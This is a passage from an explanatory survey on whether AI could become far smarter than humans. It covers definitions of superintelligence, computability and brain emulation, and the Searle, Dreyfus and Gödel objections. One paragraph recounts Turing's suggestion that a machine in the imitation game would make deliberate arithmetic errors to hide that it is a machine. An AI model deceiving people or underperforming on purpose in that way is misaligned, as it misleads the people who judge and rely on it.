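# Can AI Become Much Smarter Than Humans? The Arguments and the Evidence

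## What "smarter than humans" means and what has to be shown

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that far exceeds people in virtually every kind of thinking, from proving theorems to negotiating. People who think it could be built point out that the brain is a physical object, and that nothing known in physics makes it the most intelligent object possible. Electronic parts also run far faster than neurons, and AI systems already beat people at many tasks. A machine good at designing machines might also design a better version of itself. Each of these arguments has critics. The dispute matters outside philosophy because many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe assume that machines can become much smarter than people.

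The idea that machines could overtake people is older than the electronic computer. Samuel Butler raised it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, published in a New Zealand newspaper on 13 June 1863. The mathematician Alan Turing wrote about thinking machines in 1950 and about machines overtaking people in 1951, according to a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good took up the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), as did the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge in a 1993 essay. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to estimate when it would happen, and he published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. The word "superintelligence" now appears in the names of companies and labs. Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta set up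 Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

### How high the bar stands

Human-level AI, which many writers call AGI (artificial general intelligence), is a system that does about as well as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the level at the median human, and *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) sets it at the average human. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), a web page from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses a much stricter definition, under which the system must match the most proficient person at virtually any task, for about the price of that person's labour.

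The median person knows no organic chemistry and speaks no Portuguese, so the median is a low bar in such subjects. A machine at expert level in all of them would have no human equal, even if it surpassed no expert in that expert's own field. Genewein and colleagues grant that it would arguably already be a kind of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI (artificial superintelligence). They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are in many respects and lack only generality. Researchers use the term "jagged" for abilities that are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others.

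Three thresholds recur for superintelligence proper. One is Good's *ultraintelligent machine*, which, in the definition Chalmers quotes, can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This compares the machine with individuals, so it has to beat the best chess player at chess and the best diplomat at diplomacy, but not a whole foreign ministry. If the definition is taken literally, no machine could meet it, because humans already do some things perfectly. AI Impacts gives tic-tac-toe as an example.

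Bostrom's wording leaves room for such exceptions. In 1998 he defined superintelligence as an intellect that is "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields. He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science, and in his 2014 book he likewise wrote of virtually all domains. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, he wrote, they are not intellects and they do badly at many things a single brain does well. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

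In a 2026 Google DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for superintelligence at reliably outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The system must do this in a tenth of the time or less, so it has at most a year to beat hundreds of thousands of person-years of expert work. They specify 2010 technology because people with better tools can do more. Without a fixed date, the bar would keep rising, and in the extreme case the experts could first build a superintelligence and hand it the problem. The report also allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, which fits poorly with Bostrom's older insistence on one intellect.

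These standards differ enough to change the answer. A machine that outdid every living individual at everything would meet Good's standard, but it would fall short of Google DeepMind's test if it still lost to a pharmaceutical company with ten years to find a drug.

All three bars concern performance. Bostrom leaves open whether a superintelligence would have experiences, and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. Chalmers's own threshold is higher, requiring a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Comparing such distances requires a single scale, and he concedes that someone might deny that any one property deserves to be called intelligence. Definitions that compare machines with humans domain by domain are less vulnerable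 to this objection, since they need only compare results. Even the highest bar falls short of omnipotence, and Genewein and colleagues caution that a superintelligence might still be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate.

### Faster, more, or better

A machine could meet these standards in different ways. Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence, which he calls speed, collective and quality. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter on these forms, compares them to the ways a baker can be better, since a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

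A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest case is a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware. The emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Chen (2023), in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, quotes Bostrom's illustration that an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, four years of work would take about three and a half hours.

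A definition on the EA Forum describes collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many general domains. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* places corporations nearer to this form than to speed or quality superintelligence, though Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any present human group. Collectives do well when a problem breaks into parts that members can solve and check separately, but ten people searching for a fact in parallel finish only a little sooner than one. Collectives also react slowly to anything new. If someone steals chewing gum from a large shop, the employee at the door responds no faster than anyone else would, and any intelligence the company adds went into its procedures months earlier.

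Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in kind. A transhumanist *FAQ* observes that a dog's brain would not become equivalent to a human one no matter how much it was sped up, and some people think a machine could exceed us in the way we exceed dogs. The *FAQ* also acknowledges that the line between faster and better may not be clear-cut. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, so in a narrow sense people can compute anything a machine can. But quality in Bostrom's sense concerns what people cannot do in practice, and a person working by hand might not understand the result and would die long before reaching most results of interest.

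How strongly a piece of evidence counts depends on which of these forms it is meant to support. Anyone who accepts that human-level AI is possible, and that software is easy to copy and can run on faster chips, has already accepted much of the case for the speed and collective forms, since neither requires new insight into intelligence. The claim that AI could exceed humans in quality needs separate support.

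Even the collective form has a weakness, because more minds may not produce proportionally more. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as fast as the number of scientists rose, and blamed the way science organises attention. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The data were not public, so the figure deserves little trust, but on either explanation a million extra researchers would produce much less than a million times the research.

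Bostrom held that any of the three forms could in time develop the technology to create the other two. Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College, found this an odd conclusion about speed alone. The example of the dog gives his objection some support. Bostrom's claim seems more plausible if the faster mind can already do AI research, since it would then have centuries of working time to find a better design.

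### Four claims

The claim that superintelligence is coming can mean four things: that the laws of nature permit such a machine (it is *physically possible*), that people could make one with methods and resources within their reach (it is *feasible*), that people will build one, or that they will build one soon. Each claim implies the ones before it, so evidence against a later claim does not refute the earlier ones. A working machine would settle all four.

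According to the list of predictions in Chalmers, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Good's date passed with no such machine, which is evidence that he misjudged the timing but almost no evidence about whether physics allows one. Bostrom argued in 1998 for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, but he also warned that a study of physical feasibility shows at best what will happen if people want it, and cannot show when.

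Chalmers separates the claims by adding two qualifications to every premise. The first is a time limit, with human-level AI arriving "before long" (within centuries) and each later step following "soon after" (within decades). The second is "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. His conclusion is therefore about what people could do, and it leaves open whether they will do it.

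### From a brain to a machine that somebody builds

AI Impacts argues from the first claim to the third in ten steps. It concludes that people are very likely to create superhuman AI "at some point", but gives no date.

The first four steps argue that superhuman AI is physically possible. Step 1 uses human brains as an existence proof, an actual case showing that human-level intelligence is possible. AI Impacts sets its human level so high that one brain is not enough, because no single person can do every job as well as the best person in it. The whole population can, if the cost of a task is counted as the labour of whoever does it. Step 2 is that we know of no reason to think people are near the limit of possible intelligence. They are near the limit at tic-tac-toe, and choosing lunch more intelligently would gain them little, but Go left plenty of room for improvement, and even trivial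 tasks could be done faster or more cheaply. AI Impacts says it has seen no careful accounting of how much room there is. Step 3 adds the advantages of machines, which don't have to fit through a birth canal or run on a brain's energy budget. Step 4 concludes that superhuman AI is very likely physically possible.

Step 5, from possible to feasible, is the easiest to miss. The water at Niagara Falls moved in one exact pattern over the last ten minutes, so that pattern is possible, but people may never be able to reproduce it on purpose. AI Impacts sees two obstacles. It is hard to specify where each bit of water should go, and even with a good specification, small errors at the start soon grow large because the flow is chaotic. Parents can make human brains without knowing how, but this does not show that engineers can make something else that thinks as well as a brain does.

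AI Impacts then states that these obstacles do not appear to apply to superhuman intelligence. The claim needs more argument than the page gives it, but there is a fair case for it. Niagara is hard because only one pattern counts as success, whereas a vast range of designs might count as intelligent. A footnote offers a tougher comparison with hash functions, which scramble an input so that nobody can work back to it from the output. One can check whether an input is right and still have no way to find it. If intelligence were like that, engineers could search for ever without success. But engineers can build on a half-competent program, which already does useful work, whereas a wrong guess at a hash function's input gives no hint of how close it was.

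The argument therefore depends heavily on step 6. According to this step, current AI systems do many human-like things at some level of performance, so reaching the human level is unlikely to require methods so different that they are out of reach. The conclusion, step 7, is that people can very likely create superhuman AI.

The remaining steps concern motive. Step 8 is the claim that such systems would be worth at least as much as the world's labour market, and step 9 is that their creators would capture a good part of that value, as sellers of software do. AI Impacts calls step 9 relatively uncertain because social or legal consequences could cancel the reward. In October 2025, for example, hundreds of public figures signed a call for a ban on developing superintelligence. Step 10 is the conclusion that people will probably build such systems.

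If all ten steps hold, they establish only that AI can become "superhuman", which on this page means equal to people at virtually everything and substantially better at some things. That is well below any of the three thresholds for superintelligence. Showing that a machine could become far better than people at nearly everything takes a further argument, and Good's suggestion that machines would design better machines is one attempt at it.

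The evidence in the wider debate bears on different parts of this chain.

| Kind of evidence | Where it bears | Which claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of computation | Step 1: whether a machine can do what a brain does | Possible |
| Evolution and differences between natural minds | Steps 1, 2 and 5: a process without foresight produced minds, some much abler than others | Possible, with some support for feasible |
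| Brains and computers compared as hardware | Step 3: the physical advantages of machines | Possible; feasible where cost is the obstacle |
| Contests at a single task | Step 2: whether the best people are near the ceiling | Possible, one task at a time |
| Tests of general-purpose systems | Step 6: how much of human ability present methods reach | Feasible; the trend also bears on soon |
| Models of self-improvement | The gap after step 10, between superhuman and superintelligent | Feasible and soon |
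| Expert forecasts | Steps 7 and 10, each judged as a whole | People will build it, and when |

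## The argument from computation: if a brain can think, a machine can

Human brains show that some arrangements of matter can think as well as people do. A sceptic may still doubt that an electronic machine could do the same, since brains are living tissue. The usual reply is that the material makes no difference if what a brain does is a process that a computer can also carry out. With the right program, a computer could then do whatever the brain does. Turing argued along these lines in the early 1950s, and later writers tried to ground the argument in physics.

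### The universal machine

The argument starts from a result that Turing published in 1936. He wanted to know what a person can work out by following rules with pencil and paper. Logicians call a procedure of this kind, such as long multiplication, an effective method. It is a finite list of exact instructions that leads to the result in a finite number of steps and requires no insight. Turing described an imaginary machine that does this kind of work. It has a paper tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. A rule might make the machine replace a 1 with a 0, move one square to the right and switch to a different internal state.

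Each of these machines does one job, but Turing showed that a single *universal machine* can do the job of any of them. Someone writes a machine's table of rules on the tape, and the universal machine looks up each rule and carries it out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the universal machine is a bare logical model of almost every modern computer, which has one memory for both instructions and data and a control mechanism that carries out the instructions.

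*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a wheel that makes a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it, and a lamp that lights in one of the wheel's three positions. Six table entries give the wheel's next position for each combination of current position and lever setting, and three more show whether the lamp is on in each position. A computer that stores these nine entries can work out what the wheel would do and switch its own lamp on and off at the same moments. With enough memory and speed, it could do this for any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states.

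What the computer is made of does not matter either. People often attached importance to the fact that brains and computers both run on electricity, which Turing thought was a superstition. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a universal computer made entirely of mechanical parts, but he never finished it. It would have been about 100 times slower than the Manchester computer Turing used, but with enough storage it could have run the same programs.

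### Turing's case for thinking machines

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who tries to tell which is which while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, he restated the question with a man as the other player, so that the interrogator has to tell machine from human. People now call this version the Turing test.

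The interrogator may ask about anything, from sonnets to chess. In one of Turing's specimen answers, the machine takes half a minute to add 34,957 and 70,764 and is wrong by a hundred. He later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine, so the test partly measures acting. Turing conceded that a machine might fail because it thinks in a very different way from a person, so failure is weak evidence that it can't think.

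Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator had no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, a tiny part of a modern phone's memory but about six thousand times the capacity he gave for the Manchester machine. Estimates of the brain's capacity at the time ranged from ten billion to a million billion binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end, and he thought that only a very small fraction was used for higher types of thinking, while most of the rest probably stored visual impressions. He was not worried about speed, because the computer parts most like nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells themselves.

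No such machine existed by 2000. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) reported that interrogators in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human more often than they chose the real person, when the model was told to adopt a humanlike persona. Turing's date was about 25 years too early, and he had allowed far too little storage, but he was right that a digital computer could pass for human in such a conversation.

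Turing expected the programming to be the hard part. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if none of their work had to be thrown away. He suggested that it would be quicker to write a program that resembled a child's mind and then teach it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with rather "little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would make it fairly easy to program. If one child machine learned badly, the experimenter would try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

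The teacher would train the machine partly with rewards and punishments. A reward signal makes the machine more likely to repeat whatever led up to it, and a punishment signal makes it less likely. Turing noted that these signals carry little information. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before he could recite it. The teacher would therefore also need a way to give the machine orders in a language. Turing experimented with one such machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

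Turing (1951) returned to the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and making it more elaborate through a suitable range of experience. Its teacher would have two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. He also wanted the machine to have a random element, so that its experiences would not fully determine its behaviour. In the 1950 paper, he had explained that randomness is useful because learning is a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. A systematic search may have to start with a long stretch that contains no solutions, whereas random guesses are not confined to that stretch.

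Companies now train language models in a way much closer to this than to having sixty programmers write out a mind by hand. Engineers specify a network and a learning procedure, and the network acquires most of its abilities from text and feedback. Turing also foresaw that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

### From procedures to physical systems

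None of this proves that a program for thinking exists. Turing admitted in 1950 that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and most of his paper answers objections. He came closer to a positive argument in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951. He argued that a digital computer can replace any rival calculating machine, though not a bulldozer or a telescope, so if brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain.

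Turing also listed three assumptions that a critic could reasonably dispute. The first is that the brain's behaviour can be predicted by calculation, at least in principle. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy rules this out. The second is that the computer has enough memory and speed, and the third is that somebody can find the program. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* Turing compared the task to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, without enough paper and without knowing what to write.

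Later writers restated the argument in terms of physics. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, set it out in order to reject it. In simplified form it runs:

1. The human brain is a physical system, and its behaviour follows physical laws.
2. A computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as the purpose requires.
3. Therefore a computer can do what a brain does.

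Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain is physical but argue that nobody could ever obtain the equations and starting conditions needed to simulate it.

People often defend the premise about simulation by citing the *Church-Turing thesis*, which does not support it. Alonzo Church and Turing proposed the thesis independently in the 1930s. Turing's version holds that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method, meaning any procedure a person could follow by rote with pencil and paper. The evidence for the thesis is good, because logicians have tried to define "effective" in very different ways and every definition has picked out the same class of mathematical functions. But a brain does not work by following written instructions, and the thesis does not cover what physical objects in general can do. The philosopher John Searle overlooked this in 1992 when he wrote that, given Church's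 thesis, it follows trivially that a computer can simulate the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Church's and Turing's arguments for the thesis do not support claims of this kind.

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a principle that, if true, implies a machine can simulate a brain. The principle is that a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. Deutsch saw that a Turing machine could not meet this standard, because quantities in classical physics vary continuously and a Turing machine moves in discrete steps. He claimed, without a proof, that a universal quantum computer could. A weaker version of the principle is only that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy.

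Even the modest version remains an open question. Robin Gandy showed in 1980 that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any discrete, deterministic device that meets four conditions, which include a minimum size for its parts and a maximum speed for its signals. His proof does not cover continuous systems. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a system obeying the ordinary wave equation can start from computable conditions and then behave in a way that no Turing machine can even approximate. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions could occur in nature. Physicists and philosophers also disagree about whether genuine randomness, if it exists, would refute the principle.

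This gap weakens the argument less than it might seem to. A wave that no computer could simulate would refute the general principle, but it would matter for brains only if they used the same physics. A machine also does not have to match a brain exactly. Turing made this point in 1950 when he answered the objection that the nervous system is continuous. Suppose an interrogator asks a differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine, for the value of pi. A digital computer could not predict its exact answer, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely, and the interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, a program that replaced a mathematician would need to produce mathematics as good as hers, but would not need to predict exactly what she would write.

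If brains turned out to do something that no computer can simulate, that would rule out digital computers but not every machine. Engineers might still build a device that used the same physical process as the brain. The claim that a thinking machine is physically possible therefore needs little more than the first premise. The premise about simulation matters because computers are the machines people know how to build and program.

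### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would turn the argument into a construction plan, and Chalmers relies on it as one route to human-level AI. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) described how it might work in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The work has three stages:

- **Scan.** Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice under a powerful microscope.
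- **Translate.** Software traces the neurons through the images, finds the connections between them and turns the result into a model, with an estimate of how each part behaves.
- **Run.** A computer runs the model and connects it to a body, simulated or robotic, so that it has something to sense and control.

The plan is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence. The builders need to know how neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons) behave, and they rely on the copied wiring for the rest. But nobody knows how much detail to copy. Sandberg and Bostrom consider levels of detail from whole brain regions to single molecules, and the finer levels need far better scans and far more computing power.

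AI Impacts's comparison with Niagara Falls applies more strongly to brain emulation than to AI in general, because an emulation has to reproduce one particular pattern, while Turing's child machine could use any design that learns well. If every step works, emulation is the route that most clearly leads to a thinking machine, but it may be much harder than the alternatives.

Progress so far supports this. The most common form of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, no simulation reproduces everything the worm does. The map shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out much of what determines how strongly one neuron affects another and how that effect changes with experience.

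Researchers have got further with some of the fruit fly's behaviour. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a working model in which every neuron follows the same simple equation and the number of synapses sets the strength of each connection. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions they tested. This is encouraging for the roadmap, since a crude model of each neuron was enough to get several short pathways right. But the model cannot learn, and it leaves out hormones and most of what makes a hungry fly behave differently from a full one.

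Much larger simulations exist, but the number of neurons is a poor measure of how close a simulation is to an emulation. In 2005 a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain took 50 days on 27 processors to cover one second of activity, and it did not copy the wiring of any actual person. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's, and by 2026 nobody had emulated a mouse brain, let alone a human one. These results are evidence that emulation is far off, but they do not weaken the premises of the argument.

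### Searle's Chinese room

Searle accepted that a computer could simulate a brain, but he denied that it would understand anything as a result. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) he imagined himself in a room with Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, a language he does not know. He matches the shapes against the rule book and passes back other characters. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running those rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

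Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and he would still not understand a word. Other critics suggested a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied that simulating a brain does not produce understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm does not make anyone wet.

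The outcome of this dispute has little bearing on whether machines can become smarter than people. Searle's story assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the questions were about chemistry, the room would answer them well, and superintelligence is usually defined by this kind of performance. The rainstorm example also fails for most intellectual work. Simulated rain gets nobody wet because wetness is a physical effect, but a simulated calculator gives the correct sum, and a proof is valid no matter what produced it.

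Turing had dealt with a similar objection thirty years earlier. In his 1949 Lister Oration, Professor Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, you could only be sure that a machine thinks by being that machine. By the same standard, nobody could be sure that other people think. Turing did not claim to have explained consciousness, and he thought his question about the imitation game could be answered without explaining it.

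### Dreyfus on skill

The reply to Searle assumes that a program could perform as well as a person. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted this. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he attacked the idea that the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information. A learner driver may recite rules about when to change gear, but an experienced driver sees what the situation calls for and responds, rather than reciting the same rules faster. Dreyfus also argued that programmers could never write down common sense as a list of facts, because the program would need more rules to pick out the facts that matter in each situation, and then rules for applying those rules.

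Turing had considered an early form of this argument too. He agreed that nobody can write a rule of conduct for every situation. A driver may know to stop at red and go at green, but a faulty traffic light might show both. However, he distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which govern a person's body whether or not anyone knows them. People may lack complete rules of conduct and still be subject to complete laws of behaviour. Such laws can be very hard to discover by observation. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next reply.

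Dreyfus did not deny that a physical device could in principle reproduce the behaviour of the nervous system. He criticised the AI research of his time, in which programs manipulated symbols for things such as dogs and tails by rules that people had written. His criticism of that method has held up well, but learning systems have undermined the conclusion that computers cannot have the skills he described. Nobody writes the rules by which a neural network recognises a face or continues a sentence. Training adjusts very many numerical weights until the outputs improve, and the engineers usually cannot state any rule that the finished network follows. The computer still executes exact instructions, much as an expert driver's neurons obey the laws of chemistry. Language models also handle much of the everyday background knowledge that Dreyfus thought programmers could never write down.

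In the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoided his objection to explicit rules, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared something like human bodies and needs. His doubt now looks too pessimistic for work that consists of reading and writing, since models trained largely on text can hold a conversation, write programs and prove theorems. It is more plausible for skills that depend on having a body, such as nursing or carpentry.

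### Why the argument stops at the human level

If every step holds, the argument shows that a machine can do what a brain does, but not that it can do more. An emulation of an average person would be no better at chemistry than that person. Turing's game has a similar limit, because a machine much cleverer than people could win only by hiding how clever it was. In 1950 he hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", which would make them people's equals.

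Universality also sets no limit at the human level. Turing remarked in his Third Programme talk that imitating a more complicated brain would take a larger computer and a more complicated program, but not a more complicated computer. So if a mind much better than ours is physically possible and a computer can simulate it, running it would not require a new kind of machine. But the argument relies on human brains to show that a thinking brain is possible, and nobody knows of a better brain that would show the same for a smarter mind. An emulation of a human brain could run faster on better hardware, or in thousands of copies, but those gains depend on the speed and cost of computers, which the argument does not settle.

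## Claimed mathematical proofs that machines cannot match people

Some critics answer the argument from computation by trying to prove mathematically that machines cannot match people. Such a proof would be more serious than most doubts about thinking machines, because no later invention could overturn it. Most doubts concern what engineers have managed so far, and a better machine could remove them. The oldest attempt at a proof starts from a theorem of logic. Two recent ones concern how long it takes to learn human behaviour and whether anyone can model it at all.

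### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system is a list of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a machine could check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that for every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, there is a true statement about whole numbers that the system cannot prove.

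Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. He could then construct a sentence, usually called G, that amounts to "the system contains no proof of G". Suppose the system did prove G. Checking a proof is a mechanical job that arithmetic can express, so the system would also prove that a proof of G exists. That contradicts G, and a consistent system cannot prove both. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G, which means G is true. Gödel also showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

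In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines. His paper, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer that produces mathematical statements by fixed rules is equivalent to some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that the computer cannot prove.
3. A human mathematician can see that this sentence is true.
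4. Therefore the mathematician can do something that the computer cannot, whichever computer it is.

Programmers could add the unprovable sentence as an axiom, but the enlarged system would have a new Gödel sentence, and Lucas could repeat his argument against that system.

The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by following any procedure they could know to be sound, that is, to prove only true statements. Since he thinks the brain is physical, he inferred that physics must include some process that no computer can simulate, and he hoped to find it in a future theory of quantum gravity. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) that, on this view, thought could still be a kind of computation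 that no Turing machine can carry out.

The weakest step is the claim that the mathematician can see that the sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the computer can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to an earlier version of the argument in 1960. Mathematicians can be fairly confident that a short list of familiar axioms is consistent. But a system that matched everything a human mathematician can do might be as complicated as a description of her brain, and nobody could tell by reading it whether it would ever produce a contradiction. Experts have been wrong even about short lists. Gottlob Frege spent years on a formal foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell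 him it was inconsistent.

People cannot prove their own consistency either. If a mathematician's reasoning is equivalent to a consistent formal system, she can prove neither that system's consistency nor its Gödel sentence, and she would notice nothing odd. In 1962 C. H. Whitely illustrated this with a sentence that says Lucas cannot consistently assert it. Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, while Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but this does not show that they are more intelligent than he is.

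Penrose offered a different argument in 1994. Suppose a mathematician trusts her own methods completely, then learns that they are equivalent to a formal system F. She concludes that F is sound. She also trusts the larger system formed by adding to F the fact that she is F, so she accepts that system's Gödel sentence. But the larger system can prove everything she can conclude from that fact, and it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose inferred that she is not F. Chalmers replied in 1995 that a reasoner who is certain of her own soundness runs into a contradiction whether or not she is a machine. If he is right, she should give up that certainty.

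The argument also assumes that the machine never contradicts itself. A computer's circuits follow exact rules, but it can still print false statements about arithmetic, and a machine that makes mistakes can assert any Gödel sentence, including its own. Lucas answered that an inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people do not assert that 2 + 2 = 5. A system that mechanically draws every consequence of its axioms would indeed prove anything once they were inconsistent, but a program could instead stop and look for the mistake when it finds a contradiction, as mathematicians do.

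Turing had considered this argument before Lucas made it. In his 1951 talk "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he conceded that, by Gödel's theorem or some similar argument, for every machine there are cases where it gives no answer but a mathematician could. His 1950 paper describes such a case. An interrogator gives the machine a full description of another machine and asks whether that machine will ever answer "yes" to any question. For certain descriptions, the first machine answers wrongly or never answers.

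In the 1951 talk, Turing said that machines also have an advantage to weigh against this weakness. A machine that follows its rules is reliable unless it breaks down, while mathematicians make a certain number of mistakes. He believed that anyone who sometimes finds an entirely new method will also sometimes be wrong, and he observed that the most reliable people seldom find really new methods. He thought that a machine that imitated the mind closely would likewise sometimes make mistakes and sometimes come up with something new and interesting.

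Turing also objected in 1950 that people had merely asserted, without proof, that the human intellect is free of the kind of limits logicians had proved for every machine. A person might find a question that one machine could not answer correctly, but could not beat all machines at once, and some other machine might answer that question easily.

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems the mind can never solve. He preferred the first alternative but did not claim that his theorem ruled out the second. Little practical work depends on the answer, since tasks such as designing a drug or winning a negotiation do not require people to prove the Gödel sentences of their own brains.

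### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present a second proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim it shows that nobody could make a human-level machine in practice by training a program on human behaviour, because the training would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They accept for the sake of argument that thinking is computation, so they do not deny that such a machine is possible in principle.

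Their proof uses computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. If the work grows as the square of the size, a problem twice as large takes four times as long. If it grows exponentially, each small increase in size can double the time. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size.

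Suppose somebody wants to colour a map of 100 territories with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Anyone can check a finished map in a minute or two, but there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to colour it. Cleverer methods avoid trying them all, but every known method still takes exponential time on the hardest maps. Map colouring is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

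Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw error-free examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. At least one program that fits in her computer's memory behaves like a person, and she only has to find one that is at least slightly human-like.

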